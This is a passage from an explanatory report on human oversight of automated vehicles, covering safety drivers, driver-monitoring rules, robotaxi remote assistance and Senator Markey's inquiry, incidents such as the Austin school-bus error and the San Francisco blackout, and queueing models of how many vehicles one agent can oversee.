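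That ranking of causes is in tension with the NTSB's own summary of the research, which is that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. The operator broke a clear rule and could probably have saved Herzberg's life. But Uber had already caught 18 others breaking the same rule, so it had good reason to expect that an operator would be looking away when the system failed.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited speeds to 25 mph. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a new camera system immediately sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor. Uber also removed the braking delay and left Volvo's emergency braking on.

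### The work of a safety driver

There is little research on the daily work of safety drivers. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight Chinese companies between March and July 2022. Most had previously driven for a living, for example in taxis or lorries, and they averaged 6.8 years of professional driving.

The drivers had to judge continuously whether the car could handle what was coming and, if it couldn't, take over before danger arose. The Level 3 cars handed over control when necessary, but the Level 4 cars did not, so their drivers had to decide when to take over without a prompt. The drivers learned the cars' weaknesses mainly through practice, through trial and error, and from colleagues, and they preferred this to formal lessons. This knowledge is useful, but a software update can make it out of date.

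Chu and colleagues also found tension between companies and drivers over when the driver should take over. The company needs to see how the car copes, but the person inside has reason to step in early. The drivers described bearing risks created by decisions made higher up in the industry. They also said that it was unclear who would be responsible if something went wrong, and that they had few chances to advance. The researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and nine of the 26 drivers had already left the job, so the sample may not be typical. Even so, these were experienced professionals whose whole job was to watch the car, and carmakers can't expect the same of their customers.

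### Tesla's drivers

The NTSB investigated fatal and non-fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system, including one in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and one in Culver City, California, in 2018. In both, it found that the driver's inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause. After the Williston crash, it asked six carmakers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged.

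NHTSA began its own investigation of Autopilot in 2021, after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings and checks. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla's methods for keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely. It found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part.

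NHTSA immediately opened a second inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because crashes had continued and drivers could reverse part of the remedy. In October 2025 it opened an investigation into traffic violations, such as running red lights, by cars using Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), partly to determine whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene. Even an attentive driver may be unable to stop a car that suddenly pulls out against a red light.

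### How a car checks its driver

Driver monitoring is meant to detect inattention before it becomes dangerous. A sensor in the steering wheel detects the driver's hands, either by touch or by the small forces they apply. A camera, usually with infrared light so that it works in the dark, tracks the direction of the eyes and head. Software warns the driver if these signals don't match what the driver should be doing.

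*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle rules for many countries, requires driver monitoring in the Level 2 systems it covers. The original version, in force since September 2024, requires the car to check both the driver's hands and gaze. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road. Above 10 km/h, the regulation sets the following time limits for when a driver looks away and does not respond.

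| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road | 150 metres |
| 8 seconds | Repeated the request more strongly, with sound or vibration | 240 metres |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take control at once | 390 metres |
| 18 seconds | Begun to bring the car to a safe stop | 540 metres |

This version, which predates the amendments on hands-free driving, also requires a car to prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after 5 seconds without them, or after 10 if it can confirm that the driver's eyes are on the road. If the driver's inattention makes the car begin more than one such safe stop, the car must keep the system off until the driver restarts the car.

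Monitoring under these limits would probably have helped more in Tempe by changing the operator's behaviour earlier in the trip than by alerting her in the final seconds. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, so a warning after 5 seconds would have come at about the moment she looked up anyway. But her earlier glance of 26.5 seconds would have set off the whole sequence and begun a safe stop. The rules also require carmakers to deal with repeated short glances, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes.

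UNECE acknowledges the main limitation of driver-monitoring technology, which is that it cannot directly detect when a driver is looking at the road but not paying attention. Long, uneventful watching tends to produce this state.

There is stronger evidence that monitoring improves drivers' visible behaviour than that it reduces crashes. A 2024 report by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that drivers who each used Autopilot for a month learned to respond to its reminders before the warnings escalated. This did not necessarily make them more attentive. A driver who touches the wheel at every reminder may meet the system's requirements and still miss a stopped lorry. Inattentive drivers find it harder to pass checks by cameras that track their eyes, and locking out drivers who repeatedly fail such checks at least keeps the worst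 supervisors from using the system for a while.

### What supervision can achieve

The strongest evidence for in-vehicle supervision comes from tests with trained drivers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with a trained person behind the wheel. The cars were in 18 collisions or minor contacts. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over, and found 29 more. By this estimate, the drivers prevented about 60% of the contacts that would otherwise have occurred. None of the 47, real or simulated, was likely to cause severe injuries. The estimate depends on Waymo's simulations of how its cars and other road users would have behaved.

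Uber's record before Tempe also looked reassuring. The NTSB reported that Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018. In 33 of them, another vehicle ran into the Uber car. The Uber car hit something in only two. It struck a bent post in one, and in the other the operator swerved away from an oncoming vehicle and hit a parked car. Without the total mileage, these numbers don't give a crash rate. They were also a poor guide to the risk of a crash like the one in Tempe, because an operator's inattention makes no difference until the system needs the operator to intervene.

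Ordinary drivers catch many problems too. Wang and Zhou modeled human braking and found that a takeover was more likely when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the model predicted for a gap of that size. In other words, people tended to step in when the car was later to brake than they would have been.

A person supervising from the driver's seat therefore prevents crashes, but the number depends heavily on who that person is and what happens when their attention slips. An employer can have its safety drivers work in pairs, limit their hours, monitor them in real time and take them off the road. A carmaker has much less control over its customers, who may be tired, may misunderstand what the car can do, and may have bought the system so that they could watch the road less closely.

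## How does a remote person help a driverless car?

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its operator keeps staff in a remote centre who can look through its cameras and send it help. Much of what the public knows about this work comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, an American senator, who wrote to seven companies in February 2026. Six replied that their remote staff only advise the vehicle, which keeps driving itself: May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Waymo, Zoox and the lorry developer Aurora (2026). The seventh, Tesla, also lets its remote staff drive.

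### One request from start to finish

Suppose a robotaxi turns into a street where a removal van blocks its lane and a man beside the van is waving. The software first has to detect uncertainty about what to do. Waymo told Markey that its cars send a request whenever more context might help, even if they could confidently continue without it. But if the software misclassifies the man as a pedestrian hailing a friend, it may not send a request. Waymo's agents do not monitor the cars between requests, so nobody is likely to notice the mistake.

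*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) describes a second way for a car to get help, in which a fleet manager overseeing many vehicles notices one behaving oddly and calls in a remote operator. This would work for a car that has stood still for ten minutes, but hardly for one about to make a mistake.

After requesting help, the car either waits, which may block the street, or carries on and may have passed the van by the time the answer arrives. Motional's cars usually stop or slow to a crawl before they request help. Waymo's cars keep making their own decisions after asking, and the company says they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers, for example because the van drives off.

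The car then sends images and a question. Camera data is bulky, so the car has to compress it for the mobile network. Waymo's system passes the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. Motional's agents see the exterior camera and sensor views along with the car's proposed plan, and Zoox's can also hear audio from the vehicle's microphones. The connection may fail at this point, or the cameras may not show what matters, such as a second man behind the van waving traffic back.

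The agent answers the question, approves the car's plan or suggests another path, which typically takes seconds. The agent first sees the scene when the request arrives, whereas a driver would have watched it develop while approaching. Waymo assesses its agents on both correctness and handling time, which gives them reason to be both careful and quick. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification at once and has to retrain.

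Finally, the car checks the answer against what its sensors detect and either acts on it or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, an agent suggests a path and the car waits because a cyclist is about to enter that path. The check works there because the car can detect the cyclist itself. It is much weaker when the agent is wrong about whatever the car could not work out.

If the car has already stopped in a minimal risk condition, Wolf and colleagues let the operator release it if the reason for the stop has gone, enter a different manoeuvre, or switch off the automated driving system. If the new manoeuvre fails, for instance because the network is poor, the car stays where it is until someone comes to move it. Wolf and colleagues assume that the car always reaches a safe stop by itself, but the robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles did not.

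Remote staff also help after a crash. After a Waymo car struck the child in Santa Monica, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb, the NTSB reported.

### Who plans and who controls

The exchange about the van is remote assistance because the agent's input never goes directly to the controls. Shi and colleagues, a group from German research institutes and industry, distinguish remote assistance from remote driving using three stages in the vehicle's software. "Sense" covers where the car is, what is around it and what other road users will probably do. "Plan" covers choosing an action, such as waiting or overtaking, and then a path and a speed. "Act" turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking, and only input at this stage counts as remote driving.

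The equipment on the operator's desk therefore doesn't determine whether the operator is driving or assisting. Shi and colleagues imagine software that has misclassified a shadow as an obstacle, and an operator who uses a steering wheel and pedals to steer straight on. If the software uses the steering input only as a sign that the shadow is harmless, and then drives over it under its own control, the operator has assisted, not driven.

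Wolf and colleagues add a third type, remote intervention, in which a person overrides the vehicle without driving it. The person may allow the vehicle to start, order it to stop safely, shut it down, or sound its horn. Shi and colleagues mention this category but do not adopt it, and class shutting down a defective vehicle as assistance. The separate name is useful because a vehicle may not follow advice, but it is not meant to override an order to stop.

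| Type | Who plans | Who controls steering and brakes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote assistance | The vehicle, with the person's help | The vehicle | Confirming that the car may pass the van |
| Remote intervention | The person decides whether the vehicle moves or stops; the vehicle plans how | The vehicle | Ordering a safe stop |
| Remote driving | The person, sometimes following a path that the vehicle proposes | The person, sometimes within limits that the vehicle enforces | Steering out of a dead end |

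If a Waymo car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move off the lane at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. Waymo does not consider this remote driving, and told Markey in February that nobody had used the feature outside training. By Shi and colleagues' test, the classification depends on whether the prompt goes through the car's planning software or straight to the controls, and Waymo did not specify which.

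### What delay does to each

Network delay, or latency, is the time data takes to travel between the vehicle and the person. For Waymo's agents abroad, the median is about 250 milliseconds each way. In that time, a car travels 1.1 metres at 10 mph and 4.5 metres at 40 mph.

In remote driving, this delay occurs twice, once as the picture travels to the driver and again as the command travels back to the car. The driver also needs time to react. The table below assumes a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction and a reaction time of one second.

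| What has happened | Time | Distance at 10 mph | Distance at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The picture has reached the person | 0.25 seconds | 1.1 metres | 4.5 metres |
| The picture and the command have both travelled, with no reaction time | 0.5 seconds | 2.2 metres | 8.9 metres |
| The same, with one second to react | 1.5 seconds | 6.7 metres | 26.8 metres |

The car travels each of these distances before it begins to brake. Delay also affects steering, because a remote driver who corrects a drift sees the result late and may correct too much. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Senator Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote assistance.

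The same delays affect an order to stop. Even an operator who was already watching could not reliably save a pedestrian who stepped out 20 metres ahead of a car moving at 40 mph. The vehicle has to avoid collisions by itself, and Waymo states that it does not design its requests for remote help to prevent them.

The effect of delay on remote assistance depends mainly on whether the car is moving. If the car is stopped, delay only lengthens the wait, unless the scene changes before the agent's answer arrives. For example, a child may walk into a gap that was empty when the agent approved it. The car should detect the child and stay stopped. However, Shi and colleagues warn that the car may no longer avoid collisions reliably if the agent has told it to disregard something in that gap.

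Markey criticised Waymo for using staff in the Philippines, partly because of the delay. Waymo replied that network routes matter much more than physical distance, and that its two American centres have the same delay although they are over 1,000 miles apart. Its delay is still longer overseas, at 250 milliseconds against 150 in America. But the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds", so if it takes five, the extra 100 milliseconds each way add about 4%. The time the agent needs to understand the scene matters far more.

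### What the companies told Markey

The table combines the companies' letters with figures that some of them later gave to Markey's staff.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Driving licence | One-way delay | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | US | Not given | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | US | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Nevada | US, except for a few staff with a disability | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | No |
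| Nuro | United States | US | 200 ms | No |
| Tesla | Texas and California | US, held for at least three years | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No |
| Zoox | United States | US | 333 ms at worst | No |

These figures describe performance and are not safety limits. Several companies design their vehicles to pull over or stop if the connection becomes too poor, but none stated the delay at which this happens. Senator Markey's office concluded that each company is in effect setting its own standard.

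Only Waymo gave a staff number. Its *Advice, not control* (2026), a public statement that accompanied its letter, reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half are in the United States, including the whole team that deals with collisions and the police. The rest are in the Philippines and must hold a Philippine driving licence. Markey objects that a foreign licence does not show knowledge of American road rules. Waymo answers that it trains these agents in the local rules and that they never drive the cars.

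Working hours also differ. Aurora assigns its staff 12-hour shifts with breaks to cover day and night. May Mobility's shifts last 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. All seven companies described rules on drugs and alcohol, and all but Motional said they check driving records or require clean ones.

All seven declined to say how often remote staff step in, for differing reasons:

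- Waymo called the numbers trade secrets that would show competitors how its engineering and its expansion were progressing. It added that a raw count would mean little, since the cars resolve most requests without an answer.
- May Mobility also claimed confidentiality, and argued that its rate keeps changing and that companies do not measure these things in the same way.
- Nuro cited security and privacy as well as business secrets, while Tesla cited trade secrets.
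- Aurora replied only that the frequency varies and that it is confident in its procedures.
- Motional and Zoox left both the number and a reason out of their letters.

The argument about comparison has some merit. Waymo's requests include checks on whether a cabin is clean, and a count that combined these with requests about blocked lanes would be misleading. Markey anticipated this problem by also asking what share of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. A company could answer that without revealing how its software works. Without the numbers, nobody outside Waymo can check its statement that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests alone.

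The companies offered some signs of progress. Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This drop in share shows that Motional's cars have improved at one task, but not how often they need help overall. Waymo wrote that its requests per mile had fallen materially, without saying from what level.

Waymo's other figures give a loose upper limit on the time agents spend helping each ride. With 70 people on duty at any time, the agents work 11,760 hours a week. Across 400,000 weekly rides, that is at most about 1.8 minutes per ride, assuming they never pause. Since an exchange takes seconds, agents could be answering several times per ride or only once every 50 rides.

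Markey also asked about crashes and near misses in which remote assistance played a part. Motional replied that it had none. Waymo withheld the information as confidential, five weeks after one of its agents gave a wrong answer about a school bus. Tesla did not answer the question in its letter, although its remote operators had by then crashed two cars. Zoox pointed to its public crash reports, which would not normally include errors that caused no crash.

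### Tesla's remote driving

Tesla told Markey that it uses remote driving only as a last resort, to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. The system checks the quality of the connection and the state of the car before accepting commands.

Three of these drives are known to have ended in a crash. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes them based on Tesla's filings with the regulator.

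| Date | Why the car needed help | What the operator hit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | It would not move forward | A metal fence, after mounting the kerb | 8 mph |
| January 2026 | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | A temporary construction barricade | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | It had stopped in a dead end in Houston | A hidden tree stump, on a grassy slope | 2 mph |

The first two crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor in the car and no passengers, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Nobody was hurt in Houston, and the damage was minor.

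The speed limit probably reduced the damage but did not prevent the crashes. At 9 mph a car covers 6 metres in 1.5 seconds, which is a long way when a fence or building site is close by. Tesla's accounts do not establish whether the cause was delay, a poor view or misjudgement. Shi and colleagues describe software on the vehicle that can block a remote driver's steering if it would lead to a collision. Either Tesla's cars lacked this protection or it failed to recognise a fence and a barricade.

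Crash reports cover only collisions, so Electrek's remark that every remote intervention in them ended in a collision does not show how risky remote driving is. Tesla has not disclosed how many remote drives ended without a crash. Still, three crashes are notable for a service that had only about 16 active cars in Austin and three in Houston in mid-2026.

### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, stopped in the right-hand lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction, a turning lane, no central divider and a speed limit of 35 mph. It was daylight, and the road was dry. An empty Waymo car was approaching in the eastbound lane nearer the middle.

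The preliminary report by the NTSB sets out what happened next, partly from video:

1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it in the next lane.
3. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the eastbound lane beside the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
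6. The Waymo car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

In all, six vehicles passed the bus illegally. None of them hit anyone.

The Waymo car at first made the correct decision and did better than the human drivers around it. Waymo relies on remote assistance as an extra layer of safety, but here the agent's answer led the car to make a dangerous decision instead. The company's school-bus recall a month earlier had a different cause, a software fault.

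The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The Office of Senator Markey asked whether the agent lacked an American licence or was looking at an outdated picture. Neither seems likely to be the main cause. The agent was in Michigan, and the signals were already on when the car stopped, so a picture a fraction of a second old should still have shown them.

The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combines two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was one with its signals off. The agent may also have assumed from the passing cars that traffic was free to go. Both explanations are guesses, and the investigators would need the agent's account and the images on the screen to test them.

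The NTSB has not yet issued a final report or determined a probable cause. Its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page listed the case as ongoing in June 2026, and the preliminary report online in September was still marked as subject to change. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028. The NTSB has also begun investigating another Waymo car that passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

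### Should the car accept an answer that contradicts its sensors?

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice, but he cites the Austin case as a reason for doubt. The assurance may well hold for advice that would make a car hit something it has detected. On East Oltorf Street, though, the lane past the bus was apparently clear, so a check for obstacles would have found nothing wrong. The danger was that a child might be about to cross, as the bus's lights and stop arms indicated, and the car had requested remote help in interpreting those signals.

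A car that always trusted its sensors over the remote agent could not benefit from the agent's help. It would stay stopped in front of a harmless shadow, however often the agent confirmed that the road was clear. But if the car always accepted the agent's answer, a single mistake by the agent could cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

A better rule would weigh the software's confidence against the agents' reliability. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. In 1,000 such requests, the signals are active in 900, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 18 of those. The signals are off in the other 100, and agents correctly answer "No" in 98. So 18 of the 116 "No" answers, or about 16%, are wrong. That would be far too much doubt for a car to drive past a school bus, even though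 the agents are nearly always right.

The car's response to that doubt should depend on how much harm waiting could do. Waiting behind a school bus does little harm, since everyone else is supposed to stop too and the bus will soon move off. There, the car could reasonably require stronger evidence for an answer that lets it go than for one that keeps it still. The same caution could do harm at an emergency scene, where a stationary car may be blocking an ambulance.

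The software could also alert the agent to the conflict. A message that the car has detected flashing red lights, with a request to look again, would make it harder to give a wrong answer by accident. Alternatively, the software could send the question to a second agent. With the figures above, if the two agents erred independently, both would answer "No" with the signals off in about 96 of every 1,000 requests, and with the signals on in only about 1 of every 2,800. That would cut the remaining doubt from 16% to about 0.4%. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two people given the same unclear picture and ambiguous question are likely to make the same mistake.

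## How many vehicles can one person oversee?

Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 vehicles. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, how long each request takes to answer and how many requests arrive at the same time. Queueing theory, developed a century ago for the same problem in telephone exchanges, also applies here.

### Oversight as a queue

The request rate is the number of requests the fleet sends per hour, and the handling time is how long an agent spends on each. The handling time and the number of agents determine the capacity, which is the most requests the team can answer in an hour. The load is the request rate divided by the capacity.

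Companies don't publish their request rates, so this example uses illustrative numbers. If 3,000 vehicles each send two requests an hour, the agents receive 6,000 an hour. An agent who spends 30 seconds on each can answer 120 an hour, so 70 agents can answer 8,400. On average, 50 agents are busy and 20 are free, a load of 71%.

A robotaxi could plausibly request remote help twice an hour. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) cites a press report that Cruise's robotaxis in San Francisco needed help every 2.5 to 5 miles, which is two to four times an hour at an average of 10 mph.

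With these figures, an agent who was never idle could serve 60 vehicles. A company can't staff its centre that tightly, because requests arrive unevenly. The table shows the average wait with 70 agents if requests arrive independently and at random.

| Requests per hour | Load | Share of requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 71% | 0.5% | Under 0.01 seconds |
| 7,560 | 90% | 29% | 1 second |
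| 7,980 | 95% | 57% | 5 seconds |
| 8,316 | 99% | 90% | 39 seconds |

Between the last two rows, requests rise by 4% but the average wait grows about eightfold, because agents can clear a backlog only with their spare capacity. At 71% load, they can answer 2,400 more requests an hour than arrive, so they clear a backlog of 50 requests in 75 seconds. At 99% load, they can answer only 84 more an hour than arrive, so the same backlog takes 36 minutes.

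When requests exceed 100% of the agents' capacity, the agents never catch up. If requests triple to 18,000 an hour, the backlog at first grows by 9,600 an hour, or 160 a minute. Growth then slows, because a car waiting for an answer doesn't send new requests. If every car stops while it waits, the backlog levels off at about 1,600 stopped cars, more than half the fleet, and each waits about 11 minutes. Most of that backlog would build up within the first half hour.

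An hourly average can hide a surge. If 1,000 cars reach dark traffic lights in the same minute and all request confirmation, the total for that hour rises from 6,000 requests to 7,000, still well below capacity. But the agents can answer only 140 a minute, so the last of the 1,000 cars waits about seven minutes. Because ordinary requests keep coming in, the agents need about 25 minutes to catch up.

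### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the street for answers.

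KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis were stuck for two minutes or longer. That figure is almost certainly the number of stops rather than cars, because Waymo listed only 829 vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. in a filing to California's utilities regulator.

The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, reported that at least three of the cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and in at least two of those cases first responders moved the car.

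The city also had trouble reaching the company. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Waymo eventually suspended its robotaxi service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. It resumed service the next day.

Waymo's explanation is plausible but incomplete. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second confirmation, the work would have taken about 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes for 70 agents doing nothing else. With only the spare capacity in the example above, they would have needed about three hours. So the requests must have come close together, the answers must have been slow, or the cars must have sent many other requests as the streets filled up. Far fewer than 70 agents may instead have been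 available for this work.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". The law professor Bryant Walker Smith describes a possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He writes that companies in this industry often have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays keep growing. Some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so agents who answered requests in order of arrival might have spent time on cars that could not move until another car did.

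At a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologised and said it had adjusted its driving software, given its hotline staff more training and created a system for prioritising problems. It had already begun giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026) adds that the company had strengthened its arrangements for bringing in extra staff, but gave no numbers.

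Waymo would not tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic, its ratio of remote staff to cars, or when it would have more capacity. It had published its national staffing figures the month before, but the relevant figure for the blackout is the number of agents who were free to help San Francisco that evening.

### Other fleet-wide stoppages

On March 31, 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the streets of Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the cars began stopping at 8:57 p.m., some of them on an expressway. Nobody was injured, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped cars.

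One passenger spent nearly two hours in a car on Wuhan's Third Ring Road while lorries passed on both sides. His calls to the number on the car's screen kept disconnecting automatically, though he eventually reached customer service another way, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The trouble in Wuhan apparently began with a fault that stopped the cars, whereas in San Francisco a surge in requests overwhelmed the people answering them.

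San Francisco had another stoppage on July 4, 2026, when Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so these cars have to wait for a tow truck.

That second queue moves much more slowly. A tow operator quoted in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* said crews can spend ten minutes to an hour just looking for a car, because Waymo does not share its exact location. If each retrieval took an hour, ten crews would need more than six hours to collect the 63 cars from the December blackout.

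### How many vehicles can a person watch?

Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so each can cover far more vehicles than someone who watches continuously for problems the software misses. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), researchers at Coventry University had 24 people monitor between three and nine simulated vehicles and decide when a standby driver should step in. They did best with five to seven vehicles. With only three, they tended to call for help when the vehicle did not need it.

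According to the paper's abstract, people could cope with temporary surges to nine vehicles without performing much worse, but Rogerson (2025) reports in *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor?* that performance dropped considerably at nine. Rogerson also gives the average response time as 13 seconds. A car at 30 mph travels about 174 metres in that time, so a person monitoring vehicles could help one that was stationary or struggling but could rarely prevent a crash.

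The research review *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026) notes that some commercial plans have one person supervising more than 30 vehicles, and warns of a widening gap between what companies want and what people can do. The Coventry results support that warning if "supervising" means watching. They don't rule out one agent for 43 vehicles if the vehicles reliably signal when they need help.

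### Handling several requests at once

If one agent could help several cars at once, a company could handle a surge in requests with fewer staff. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ROADS*, tested this with 23 people aged 18 to 28, who guided simulated cars through motorway roadworks. One to four cars asked for help at the same moment, and participants had 120 seconds to get them all through. They tried three methods: drawing a path with the mouse, clicking a series of points, and choosing among paths the car suggested.

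In a study by Colley and colleagues, participants missed more requests and left cars waiting longer as the number of cars increased. Their average workload score, on a 20-point scale, rose from 5.5 with one request to 9.5 with four. Choosing a suggested path worked best and drawing one worked worst, especially with four cars. Colley and colleagues suggest that one to three simultaneous requests may be manageable.

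They also report that participants were most satisfied with two requests, but this seems to be a mistake. Lower scores on their scale mean greater satisfaction, and the average was lower with one request than with two.

The experiment's conditions favoured the operators. They were not tired, there was no network delay, and at least one suggested path always worked. They could also switch to a second car while the first drove along its path. A confirmation at a dark traffic light involves no such pause, so handling two at once would save little time.

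### Cars that make room for each other

In *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic*, Hickert, Li and Wu (2021) studied how automated cars joining a motorway could avoid needing human help. A remote supervisor takes control only if the joining car and a car already on the motorway could both reach the merge point within a few seconds. If every supervisor is busy, the car merges unsupervised, because the request can't wait.

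The share of merges that go unsupervised follows from a standard formula:

P = (aᵏ / k!) / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)

Here *k* is the number of supervisors and *a* is the average number of merges that need one at any moment. If *a* is 50, a team of 70 would miss about one merge in 730, and a team of 87 would miss fewer than one in a million. But if *a* suddenly tripled to 150, the team of 87 would miss at least 42% of merges. A team large enough to handle random variation can still miss many merges when something affects many cars at once.

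Hickert and colleagues then let automated cars on the motorway cooperate by adjusting their speed to open a gap, which also slows the human drivers behind them. With 30% of vehicles automated and cooperating, supervisors covered 99.9999% of risky merges, compared with just over 90% for the same team without cooperation. MIT News' *Exploring new methods for increasing safety and reliability of autonomous vehicles* reports a ratio of one supervisor to 47 vehicles in the cooperative case.

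That is close to Waymo's ratio, but only by coincidence. The MIT supervisors handle only merges, and they drive the cars remotely at motorway speed, which no company in Senator Markey's inquiry does. The model also assumes free-flowing traffic on a single lane and merges that occur independently of one another. It counts a merge as "covered" if a supervisor was available, whether or not the merge was safe.

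The 2024 study replaced the idealised road with a simulation based on traffic counts from 1,097 merge points in three California counties on one ordinary Wednesday. In Los Angeles County, with half of all vehicles automated and cooperating, an average of 11 supervisors were busy at a time, with a peak of 36. Putting a supervisor in every automated vehicle would have taken more than 10,000 supervisors. The simulation left out breaks and the time needed to switch tasks, and it did not include an unusual day.

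Sharing one team among the three counties reduced the number of supervisors needed, because the counties were not all busiest at the same time. A national remote centre has the same advantage, but a blackout in one city could also delay responses to cars in other cities.

### Choosing which car to help first

When requests outnumber agents, a person or a system has to decide which to handle first. *FleetAgent* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a language model that rates each vehicle's need for attention from 0 to 10. To save bandwidth, each car sends about 40 kilobytes of data describing the road, nearby objects and its planned path, instead of 25 megabytes of camera images.

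Ranking can shorten the waits that matter most, although it does not shorten the average wait. If 80 of the 1,600 stopped cars in the earlier example were blocking emergency vehicles, 70 agents could answer all 80 in about 35 seconds if the system identified those cars correctly.

FleetAgent's score was too low, or more than two points too high, in 12.1% of test cases. The researchers tested it on recorded scenes, with no human operators. They also created many of the bad plans by replacing a human driver's manoeuvre with a different one, so the system has not yet been shown to work on real failures.

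The scale's definition of urgency is also a problem. It reserves 10 for an immediate safety problem and gives 5 to a plan that is "safe but inefficient". A car waiting at a dark junction might well get a 5 even if an ambulance were stuck behind it. To rank the cars in San Francisco properly, the system would also need information about what each one was blocking.

### What each remedy costs

The example of 3,000 cars, each sending six requests an hour, allows a rough comparison of the remedies. Each figure in the second column would only just match capacity to demand, so a real company would have to go further to keep waits short.

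| Remedy | Change needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
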